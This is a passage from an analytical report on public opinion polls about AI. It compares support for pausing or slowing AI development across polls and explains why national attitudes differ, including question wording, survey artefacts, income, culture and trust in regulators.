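German support for control measures is higher still. In November, the digital industry association Bitkom published a poll of 1,006 people under the title *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026). IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) reported that 92% wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems, 85% wanted stricter rules for especially powerful AI, and 49% feared that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. But 56% saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk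 for humanity, so at least 48% held that view and also wanted the switch. Supporters of an off switch would give up almost nothing, since developers could install one and continue at full speed.

### "Stop", "slow down" and "pause" in American polls

The United States has enough polls to show how much the answer choices affect the results. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, the share who said AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

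The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported it in results released on September 9. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% favored a temporary pause.

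| Poll of Americans | Choices | Stop or pause | Slow down | Carry on, speed up or oppose the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, keep the current pace, speed up | 12% | 43% | 44% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, move faster | 30% | 47% | 19% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% | – | 31% |
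| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a bill for a pause and a superintelligence ban | 68% | – | 25% |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Favor or oppose a temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% | – | 16% |

Support for stopping AI development ranged from 12% to 30% when respondents could choose a slowdown instead, and from 48% to 68% when a pause was the only alternative to carrying on. Many people who support a pause would therefore probably accept a slowdown. Campaigners for a halt can accurately cite the 68% figure and opponents the 12% figure, although both come from the same month.

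CBS News and Quinnipiac offered respondents almost the same four options about a week apart, but their results differ by 18 points on stopping and 22 points on stopping or slowing combined. Chance would explain a difference of only about four points. Quinnipiac specified "powerful AI systems" and gave a purpose and an end point for both stopping and slowing, while CBS News asked about the speed of AI research and development in general, which could include work on cancer drugs. The pollsters also recruited respondents differently, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

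Data for Progress and Verasight each described a proposal and asked whether people supported it. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, especially on subjects they have thought little about, so this format usually produces higher support than asking people to choose between two positions. Verasight also began by saying that "some experts" had proposed the pause. The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so its 68% figure doesn't show how many people support either measure alone.

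In the October poll for The Economist, 71% said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll that Labow described and 59% in a January Fox News poll, which asked about the "use" of AI rather than its development. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported another September poll in which only half of voters said so. These figures measure opinion of AI's current pace rather than support for action.

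The difference between thinking AI is developing too fast and wanting to slow it down is largest among Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of them said AI was developing too fast, but in the CBS News poll only 41% wanted companies to slow down or stop. Among Democrats the figures were 76% and 68%. Yet 63% of Republicans backed the Sanders and Casar bill when Data for Progress described it to them. The gap between the parties was nine points in that poll and 27 in the CBS News poll, so whether slowing AI looks like a partisan issue depends on the wording of the question. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a 14-point gap in the Politico poll, where 58% of Kamala Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's wanted a pause, while 28% and 40%, respectively, wanted to continue.

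### A campaigner's survey

In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop "superhuman" AI. The results, reported in polling firm Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), need scrutiny because the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

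Respondents first read long descriptions of the technology. The one for superhuman AI said that many researchers believed it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of extreme risks. It also said that proponents expected enormous benefits, and the questionnaire listed benefits as well as dangers. Even so, respondents had just thought about human extinction and runaway machines at more length than most people ever do. The results therefore show what Americans may think after reading a briefing written for a campaign group, rather than their everyday views.

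Respondents also rated each policy separately, so they could support several at once. More than a third must have supported both an immediate pause and slow development. Some may have wanted one followed by the other, but others probably endorsed anything that sounded cautious. A pause was among the three most popular policies for people who scored low on a quiz about current AI capabilities, but not for high scorers, who preferred regulation like that for pharmaceuticals. Still, high scorers were more likely than low scorers to rate the risks of AI as good reasons not to develop it.

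The AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates stricter AI regulation, got even higher figures with agree-or-disagree statements. *The AI Safety Majority*, its poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 82% agreed with a statement that companies should have to demonstrate that smarter-than-human AI is controllable before building it. The statement is similar in substance to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, but its wording makes disagreement awkward, since disagreeing would mean accepting AI that nobody has shown to be controllable.

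Polls sponsored by groups that want to restrain AI tend to report high support for doing so, but Quinnipiac, which runs no such campaign, also found 77% support for slowing or stopping AI development. A sponsor's interest is a reason to check how the question was worded, but is not enough reason to discard the result.

### How much the view matters to people

In Verasight's 2025 survey, 36% of respondents strongly favored a temporary pause and 31% somewhat favored it. Strong supporters alone outnumbered all opponents by more than two to one. But almost half of the supporters only somewhat favored a pause, and their support could fall once opponents start to campaign.

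In May 2026, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 40% of registered American voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% thought it very urgent. But people can easily call an issue urgent when they don't have to rank it against others. To predict votes, pollsters would have to ask respondents to weigh AI against prices, health care and immigration. The closest international figure comes from Public First's 15-country survey earlier in 2026, in which just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns.

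Few poll questions mention the drawbacks of slowing AI. The 86% in the Quinnipiac poll who backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" accepted a delay, but the question did not mention lost income or later medical treatments. A Fox News poll from December 2025 did raise the drawback that matters most in American politics, the risk of falling behind countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of such countries. The argument for staying ahead evidently does not persuade most voters when they hear it in one sentence. Still, "careful" is an easy word to agree with, and voters who chose it may also expect the United States to keep its lead.

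The Future of Life Institute's survey offers indirect evidence on whether people support a pause even if it might delay benefits. In the survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. At least 45% must therefore have held both views. They had considered a benefit that a pause might delay, although nobody asked them how long a delay they would accept.

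Support may also weaken when people are asked about cooperating with other countries, which a mutual slowdown would require. In the May poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Some Americans who want slower development therefore seem to reject the kind of agreement that would stop foreign rivals from catching up.

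Before the November 2026 midterm elections, 23% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Data center construction was the AI issue with the most visible effect on campaigns, and Ortutay and Sanders noted its prominent role in major races. A voter may oppose a local data center without having a view on frontier AI, so this opposition does not necessarily indicate support for a pause. Some candidates combined the two issues. William Lawrence, who won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centers, later called for a pause on both data centers and AI models. A vote for him does not necessarily indicate support for either pause.

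## Why national answers differ: survey artefacts, income, work and culture

In 2024, 80% of Indonesians and 39% of Americans told Ipsos that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Part of this gap could come from how people use answer scales, how the question reads in translation, who joins an online panel, and who feels free to speak. Income, work, culture, and trust in governments and companies may explain the rest, though answers about trust are open to the same distortions.

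### Agreeing by habit

People in some countries are more inclined than people in others to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Ipsos uses agree-or-disagree statements, so a country where this tendency is strong will look more enthusiastic about AI than it is.

A pollster can measure the habit by adding the opposite statement. The numbers below are invented.

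| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that "AI products excite me" | 50% | 60% |
| Agree that "AI products do not excite me" | 55% | 60% |
| Sum of the two | 105% | 120% |
| Agree with both, out of habit | 5% | 20% |
| Excited, among everyone else | 47% | 50% |

If everyone had a view and answered consistently, the two percentages would add up to 100%. Any excess is the share of people who agreed with both statements. Excluding them leaves 40 excited people out of 80 (50%) in Country B and 45 out of 95 (47%) in Country A, which reduces the gap from ten percentage points to less than three.

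Habitual agreement may have affected the results of a survey of workers by ADP Research, part of a payroll company. According to HR Leader's *AI fears and optimism coexist in engaged markets, global survey finds*, the most optimistic countries also had more workers who feared being replaced. Egypt had the highest share of workers who strongly agreed that AI would help them in their jobs (36%), while Australians reported little optimism and little fear. Mixed feelings about AI could also explain this pattern.

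The Ipsos results limit how much acquiescence can explain. Stanford HAI notes that China and Indonesia had the highest excitement in 2025, with nervousness below 50%. People who agree with everything would also have agreed that AI made them nervous, so they must be fewer than half of the respondents. Even if they were exactly half of the Indonesians, 30 of the other 50 in every hundred would still see more benefits than drawbacks. That is 60%, well above the American 39%. Acquiescence could therefore explain about half of the gap at most, and probably explains much less.

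A related habit is choosing the ends of a scale, which matters most when a pollster counts only strong answers. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 40% of Generation Z in both India and the United States were strongly concerned about the dangers of AI. But in the 2025 Pew survey by Poushter and colleagues, Indian adults were far less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned. A preference for strong answers among Indians could be part of the reason, but the contrast doesn't prove it because the age groups and questions differ.

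### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented person, whom every respondent rates on the same scale they use to rate themselves. A vignette about AI might read, "Mei's office has started using AI to write reports. Her manager has promised that nobody will lose their job, but she still reads about layoffs every evening. How worried about AI is Mei?"

Suppose a woman in São Paulo calls both herself and Mei, a character in a survey vignette, "very worried", and a woman in Osaka calls both herself and Mei "fairly worried". A normal survey would record the Brazilian as more worried. But both interviews describe Mei identically, so the two women are probably using different words for the same level of worry. A researcher would record both as "about as worried as Mei". With several vignettes, from a carefree person to a frightened one, researchers can place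 people on a finer scale.

The method works only if people in both countries picture Mei in the same way and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. A respondent who has never heard of office layoffs may see nothing for Mei to worry about. Vignettes also make interviews longer and more expensive. Pew avoids part of the problem more cheaply by making people pick one of three answers, so nobody can agree with everything.

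### Translation and missing answers

The English word "concerned" can mean worried or interested. A Chinese translator could render it as *danyou* (worry) or *guanzhu* (paying attention), and a careless choice could make a country look more or less worried than it is.

Translation may also affect who answers. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analyzed provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 12% chose the option "had not heard of AI". Nobody in Morocco or Singapore chose it, which may reflect the questionnaire rather than everyone there having heard of AI. In one country, the estimated share of people able to judge AI changed by 32 percentage points depending on how the analysts treated "don't know" answers.

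Including people who have not heard of AI can reverse a ranking. Flanders and Nungsari sorted countries into three groups by their values, without using their views on AI. Among people who gave a view, 65.7% were favorable in the religious-traditional group (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) and 61.0% in the secular group, which includes Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States. Leaving aside people who answered "don't know" or nothing, 82.5% of the first group and 94.2% of the second had a view, and the rest had not heard of AI. When the people who had not heard of AI are included, roughly 54% of the religious-traditional group and 57% of the secular group were favorable.

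### Who joins an online panel

Online panels probably exaggerate enthusiasm for AI much more in poorer countries than in rich ones. Almost anyone in a rich country can join an online panel, but the volunteers in poorer countries tend to be urban, educated and often online, and such people like AI more. In the Pew survey, people with less education were generally more concerned, and people who were online almost constantly were more likely to be mainly excited.

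Stanford HAI gives this warning about a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, whose Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. These controls help, but they can't correct for differences between graduates who answer online surveys and graduates who don't.

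Even if Ipsos' panel represented only half of Indonesians, panel bias alone would not explain Indonesia's lead over the United States. If 80% of that half and nobody in the other half saw more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure would be 40%, which is still higher than the American one. Panel bias and acquiescence could close the gap together, but only if both were very large.

Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face and also found them less concerned about AI than Americans, so that gap does not depend on online panels. But it found Indonesians only slightly more excited than Americans. The evidence that they are much more enthusiastic comes largely from online panels and agree-or-disagree questions.

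### Fear of speaking freely

People in a dictatorship may tell pollsters what the government wants to hear. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment, in which they randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and says how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the country's leader. If the first group averages 1.50 and the second 2.17, about 67% of people must agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed a view.

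Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, ran online list experiments in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time. About 94% of respondents supported President Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, compared with 65% to 70% in the list experiments. The gap was larger for the claim that China's system of government is the best, with support of 85% to 89% in direct questions and just over 50% in the list experiments. The share who said that fear kept them from protesting was 8% when asked directly and almost 40% in the list experiments. The paper gives the average overstatement of support as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion.

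Other researchers also found concealment, though not always as much. Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found bias in all four of its measures of support for the Chinese government, but Carter and colleagues point out that its respondents were unusually young, affluent, educated and urban. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* concluded that a majority of Chinese people trusted the central government even after allowing for exaggeration.

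List experiments can also underestimate support. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) first seemed to find that Vladimir Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular in Russia than polls suggested. They then ran placebo experiments and concluded that the method itself had probably lowered the estimates. Some of the drop in China may have the same cause. But Carter and colleagues suspect that people who fear online surveillance hide their views even in a list experiment, so true support could be even lower.

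These studies asked about leaders, the political system and protest, not AI. The Chinese government promotes AI, so some respondents may see praising AI as the safe answer, but criticizing a chatbot is much less dangerous than criticizing Xi. In 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Even if that figure were as inflated as support for the political system, the true figure would be about 45%, still above the American 39%. Answers about whether the government can be trusted to regulate AI deserve the most suspicion, since they come close to judging the government itself.

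Fear of the authorities also can't explain why people in freer countries such as Italy and Japan give similar answers. GlobeScan found strong concern about AI among about 13% of young Chinese, which put China near the bottom of the ranking with Italy, Thailand and Japan. However, a list experiment cannot show what Chinese people would think if they read different news. Someone who has read only favorable reports about AI can praise it sincerely.

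### Income and expected growth

People in poorer countries may welcome AI more because they have more to gain from growth. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* reports that, in Ipsos data, the public expected more benefits than drawbacks in every country with an annual income per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices. A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries also found less optimism about AI's economic effects in more developed countries. One reason it suggests is the hope of leapfrogging, in which AI lets a poorer country modernize without first training all the specialists that rich countries have.

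Pew's 2026 survey also supports an income effect. A chapter of the report that Lippert introduces finds that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. People in some other countries seem more hopeful. In Pakistan, 24% expected AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor, compared with no more than 10% in most countries, АПН reports.

But the relationship was weak in 2025. In the 16 high-income countries that Pew surveyed, an average of 36.4% of people were mainly concerned, compared with 31.6% in the nine middle-income ones. Much of that difference arose because far more people in the middle-income countries gave no answer. Among those who did answer, the averages were 37.4% and 35.4%. The share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. In the World Values Survey, the secular group of mostly rich countries was more favorable (61.0%) than a mixed group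 of ten mostly middle-income countries, including Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan (57.3%).

The exceptions are large. Singapore, Israel and South Korea are rich but relatively positive about AI, while middle-income Brazil is among the most worried countries. Brazil's result is probably not due to chance, because an older study found similar worry across its region. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*, 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean expected AI to be mostly harmful in around 2020, the highest share in any region, compared with 47% in North America and 11% in East Asia.

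Within countries, by contrast, better-off people are often less worried about AI. Pew found more concern among people with less education, and Flanders and Nungsari found that people with more education and resources tended to judge AI more favorably in many of the groups they studied. So people in a richer country can be more worried on average, even though the better-off among them are less worried than the rest. If income matters, it probably works through something the whole country shares, such as its mix of jobs or its politics, rather than through personal income.

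People's expectations of economic growth might explain the exceptions better than current income does. Singaporeans and South Koreans have seen their countries become rich within a lifetime and may expect technology to keep helping them. Japan fits this explanation less well, because its economy has grown slowly for decades but relatively few Japanese people are worried about AI. These surveys compare countries by current income rather than expected growth. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to ask the same people about both economic growth and AI.

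### Exposure to job loss

Generative AI mainly does office and service work, which is more common in rich countries. If people fear for their jobs, people in those countries should be the most worried. Pew's 2026 survey supports this, as people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

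But people who expect AI to reduce jobs aren't necessarily worried about it. South Koreans show little concern about AI overall, yet 76% told Pew that they expect it to lead to fewer jobs. However, Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of South Koreans thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. The difference probably comes from the questions, since so many people are unlikely to have changed their minds in a year. Pew asked about the next 20 years and allowed people to answer "not much difference", while the other survey asked whether AI was generally more likely to create or eliminate jobs.

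Comparing people within a country should be a better test of whether personal risk drives the answers, because they share the same government and news. These comparisons give little support to that idea. In June 2026, 63% of Americans aged 65 and over expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 73% of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center, although most people over 65 have retired and have no job to lose. Older respondents may be thinking of their grandchildren or the country.

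Evidence on how attitudes vary by occupation is mixed. In the study from around 2020, more than 40% of construction, manufacturing and service workers considered AI mostly harmful. People then thought mainly of robots and other automation, so the result may not apply to chatbots. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, found that more workers reported potential benefits from robots and AI for their pay, safety and autonomy than reported potential drawbacks. Workers who solved complex problems or felt valued by their employers were especially positive. Attitudes may therefore also differ among people who do the same work, depending on whether they trust their employer to retrain them, for example.

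Most people also think AI threatens other people's jobs more than their own. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, 56% said AI was not likely to replace their own job within five years, and only 11% called it very likely. Fear of job loss probably adds to worry about AI in rich countries, but people mostly fear for the economy rather than for their own jobs.

### Experience of using AI

Using AI may lead people to like it, which would make countries with many users more positive about it. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in AI was similarly high. In most European and North American countries, about half used it regularly, and 40–48% trusted it.

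The evidence is weaker than it looks. The survey ran online, so panel bias may have inflated both AI use and trust in poorer countries. Stanford HAI points out that in data on whole populations, AI use is higher in richer countries, the opposite of the workplace pattern. If so, the populations that use AI more are often more worried about it. People who already like AI are also more likely to try it, so a link between use and liking doesn't show which came first.

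The study of workers in 31 countries suggests that experience with information technology can make people more cautious, perhaps because they know more about what can go wrong. Since experience could plausibly produce either confidence or caution, neither a simple comparison of countries nor an individual case can settle the matter. Economics Observatory cites estimates that over 60% of people in Singapore use AI, compared with around 35% in Britain and under 30% in Denmark. Singapore fits the idea that using AI makes people optimistic about it, but Singaporeans may use AI because they were already optimistic.

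Change over time is more informative. Between 2021 and 2026, AI chatbots became a common tool, especially among the young. Over those years, the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 55%, while the share more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Using chatbots might still have made individual users more positive, but something else would then have outweighed that effect.

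### News and science fiction

People who haven't used AI much know it from the news and films, so people should be more worried in countries where coverage is more alarming. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) asserts that frightening headlines and predictions of a job "bloodbath" are clearly lowering the mood in the United States, even though research suggests that AI has eliminated far fewer jobs than people think. This is plausible but untested, and the influence also runs the other way, because news outlets write worrying headlines for readers who are already worried.

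How much people say they have heard about AI is a crude substitute for measuring coverage. In the 2025 Pew survey, it was strongly correlated with national income (0.81, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the correlation between the share of people in each country who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned was only about 0.36, which could be due to chance with 25 countries.

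| Country | Heard or read a lot about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 28% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% |
| United States | 47% | 50% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% |
| India | 14% | 19% |

South Korea and India fit the theory that people who have heard more about AI worry more about it, since people in both countries had heard little and worried little. Japan and Brazil contradict it. Perhaps Japanese coverage is calmer than Brazilian coverage, but researchers would have to classify a large sample of news from both countries to show that.

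Science fiction may well supply the images people use when they describe AI taking control, but it may have little to do with why one country is more worried than another. A popular explanation for the difference between America and Japan is that Americans grew up with killer robots in *The Terminator* and Japanese children with friendly ones in *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*. The low level of concern in Japan fits this, but the Japanese were no more likely to be mainly excited about AI than the Germans, who have no famous tradition of friendly robots. American films are also popular in both South Korea and Italy, which are at opposite ends of Pew's ranking. An experiment could randomly assign people to watch different films, but an evening's viewing would be a poor test of the effect of growing up with them.

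### Culture and what people want from AI

A cultural explanation is useful only if researchers can identify which belief or value matters, measure it separately, and use it to predict which countries will be worried about AI. Otherwise, "culture" is just a label for the differences that income and jobs don't explain.

Dong, Conway and colleagues studied fear of AI in six occupations: doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They started from the idea that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the traits the job requires. For example, someone who thinks a care worker must be sincere, and doubts that a machine can be, will dislike the idea of an AI care worker. People in different countries expect different traits in each occupation and differ in which traits they think AI could have, so the researchers used these differences to predict how fear would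 vary between countries. They registered the prediction in advance and confirmed it with 500 people in each of 20 countries. The result shows that culture can matter in a specific and measurable way, but it concerns AI in particular jobs rather than the danger from advanced AI.

Studies of what people want from AI face a simpler problem, which is finding comparable people in each country. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compared the ethical principles that 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia preferred in AI systems. The Chinese respondents were 32.5 years old on average and the Americans 42.0, and two-thirds of the Chinese were under 35, compared with 30% of the Americans. If 60% of people under 35 and 40% of older people in both countries wanted a certain feature, the study would find 53% support in China and 46% in the United States, a seven-point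 gap due only to age. Researchers can adjust for age, but the Chinese sample included only 23 people aged 50 or over, too few to represent older people in China.

General beliefs about science predict attitudes toward AI more consistently across countries. Flanders and Nungsari trained a computer model to predict whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity from their other answers. The best predictor was whether they thought science and technology made the world better. It was among the ten most useful predictors in at least some versions of the model in all 24 countries. This could be partly because the two questions are similar, since a person who thinks technology is good will usually think the same of a particular technology such as AI.

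Broader values, including those about religion, politics and family, were much less useful for predicting what someone thinks of AI. The researchers sorted respondents into 11 types by their values and social position, such as religious traditionalists and secular individualists. The share who judged AI favorably ranged only from 49% to 62% across the types, and the differences between types accounted for 0.7% of the variation in people's answers.

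### Separating countries from people

Worry about AI can be higher in one country than in another because more of its people belong to groups that worry more, such as the old, or because similar people worry more there. A multilevel analysis tries to separate these explanations by modelling individuals and countries together, with a separate baseline level of support or worry for each country. Researchers then add individual characteristics, such as age, to the model and see how much the differences between countries shrink. If the differences almost vanish, they arose mainly because the countries have different mixes of people.

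*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) applied this design to support for military AI in nine countries. Its individual measures included people's views of the benefits and risks of AI, support for military force, and trust in the major powers. It also tested whether the effect of a trait varied by country, for example whether optimism about AI raised support for its military use everywhere. Military AI is a narrower subject than AI safety, but the same method would suit a survey about slowing AI development.

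In the World Values Survey, the link between optimism about science and attitudes toward AI varies across countries. In the secular group of countries, a one-standard-deviation difference in optimism about science went with a 14-point difference in the chance of judging AI favorably. The difference was eight points in the mixed group, and there was no clear relationship in the religious-traditional group. A model trained on the other 23 countries did little better than chance at identifying who viewed AI favorably in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia or Morocco. Campaigners and companies therefore should not expect what persuades Canadians to work in Indonesia.

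*Difference in and influences on public opinion about artificial intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) reached a compatible result with more than 32,000 people in 20 economies. The study examined education, religion, support for science, science news and institutional trust. According to Flanders and Nungsari's summary, most of these individual effects were small, and meaningful differences between economies remained.

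### Causes that move together

Rich countries tend to be older, more democratic and more individualistic, and to have more office workers. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, tried to separate some of these factors using the 47-country Melbourne data. Before adjustment, each extra point on a 0-to-10 democracy index was associated with 0.133 points less average acceptance of AI on a seven-point scale. After they adjusted for income per person, age, sex, education and AI literacy, the figure was 0.046, about a third as large.

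The link with democracy held without China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so a few repressive states don't account for it. It also held with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, or with an added measure of individualism. Controlling for democracy reduced the extra acceptance found in emerging economies by 35% to 40%, and little of it remained once the other factors were included. Some of the apparent effect of income may therefore be due to politics, or to something associated with both.

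Still, the full analysis estimates the effects of 11 factors from only 47 countries, about four countries for each factor, so adding or removing a few countries could change which factor seems to matter. With democracy alone, the model accounted for 49% of the variation in acceptance between countries, and adding AI literacy raised this to 88%. But the literacy measures include people's ratings of their own skill. Someone who gives high ratings to everything will report both great skill with AI and great acceptance of it, so part of this fit could come from the way people use scales. In poorer countries, the online panels also favor people who are both skilled and enthusiastic, which adds to the problem.

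Cross-country comparisons can't separate the effects of income, democracy, AI literacy and survey method on the gap between Indonesia and the United States, because all four differ at once. South Korea, Japan and Israel are rich democracies with low levels of concern, so neither wealth nor democracy is enough to make a country worried. High income isn't necessary either, since Brazil is worried without being rich. East Asia's low level of concern appears in the study from around 2020, in Pew's telephone surveys and in GlobeScan's results for young people, so it is unlikely to come from any one survey method. The cause could be culture, the memory of fast growth, calmer news or something else the region shares.

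Year-to-year changes in attitudes help separate slow-changing causes from fast-changing ones. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points, the largest increase in any country Ipsos surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by only two. India's income, age structure and traditions could not have changed enough in a year to explain this. New products, news coverage and politics can change that quickly, and a change in the survey panel could also have contributed.

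## Trust in governments and companies, at home and abroad

Trust in a government can change within months, faster than a country's income or traditions, because an election can replace the people who would regulate AI. Trust may also affect support for a slowdown more directly than general mood does, because someone who wants AI development to slow has to believe that a government or company could slow it and would keep its word.

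### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues report that a median of 55% had at least some trust in their own country, while 32% had little or none. The corresponding medians for the EU were 53% and 34%. Median distrust exceeded median trust for both the United States (48% to 37%) and China (60% to 27%).

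| Share with at least some trust in | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
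| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

The table includes the highest and lowest result in each column. Indians had the most trust in their own country and Greeks had the least. Trust in the EU, the United States and China was highest in Nigeria. It was lowest in Brazil for the EU, in France for the United States and in Japan for China. Both Nigerians and Greeks trusted all three foreign powers more than their own country.

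Few respondents can know how well any of these powers regulates AI. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, yet 71% had a lot of trust in India to regulate it. Many people probably answered from their general opinion of the country. In Turkey, according to Poushter and colleagues, 55% of people with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavorable view. For the United States, the figures were 57% and 12%. If opinion of a country drives trust in it to regulate AI, a ten-point rise in the share of Turks who view China favorably would raise the share who trust it by about three points. The same rise for the United States would add about five points.

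Trust also varied with people's politics. People on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI, by 45% to 21% in Spain and 53% to 15% in Australia. The survey took place in the first half of 2025, after Trump returned to office, so many respondents may have been judging the president. In Germany, 43% of AfD supporters trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. Age made the most difference to trust in China. In Spain, 54% of people under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

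### Where China leads

The 2026 Pew report that Lippert introduces has a chapter called "Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?" The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people trusted China most in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU.

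In 2025, Indonesians and South Africans already trusted China more than the United States or the EU, as did Mexicans and Argentines by narrower margins.

It is harder to say whether China's position has improved, because much of the change since 2025 could come from asking different countries. In the nine middle-income countries that Pew surveyed that year, the medians were 50% for the United States, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. The newer median is 15 points lower for the United States and four points higher for China, but none of the places that The News International names as trusting China most was in the 2025 survey. Pew Research Center reported in July 2026 that views of China had improved and views of the United States had worsened, to the point where most of the countries surveyed saw China more positively. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, told Euronews that the improvement in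 many middle-income countries probably contributes to trust in China as a regulator.

CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, covered the survey the day after Pew published it. The headline, *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), does not specify where this was true, and the summary says that China was more trusted "among 12 countries and regions". This is compatible with the published medians, but a reader could easily take it for a worldwide result. Pew surveyed 37 countries, and The News International names only five places where China came first. Even in the seven middle-income countries, the median share of people who trusted China was below half. The year before, when Pew asked in 25 countries, including most of the large Western ones, China came last.

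### Ahead, but less trusted

Public First's 15-country poll, published in June 2026, asked which country was ahead in AI. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a clear majority in 11 countries named China over the United States. Futurism lists the exceptions as Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. China's lead may have been only a plurality in Canada, Britain and France, where at least 40% named it, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Germans were the least likely to think the United States was ahead, at 23%. Public First did not poll in China.

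China did worse on trust in Public First's poll, which asked about Chinese AI models. This doesn't contradict its lead in Pakistan or Malaysia in Pew's survey, which asked about China as a regulator. A Malaysian could believe that Beijing firmly controls its AI companies and still not want to share her medical history with a Chinese chatbot. The two pollsters also surveyed different countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* points out that Public First has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic funds. Anthropic's interest in the debate is therefore no reason to doubt the poll.

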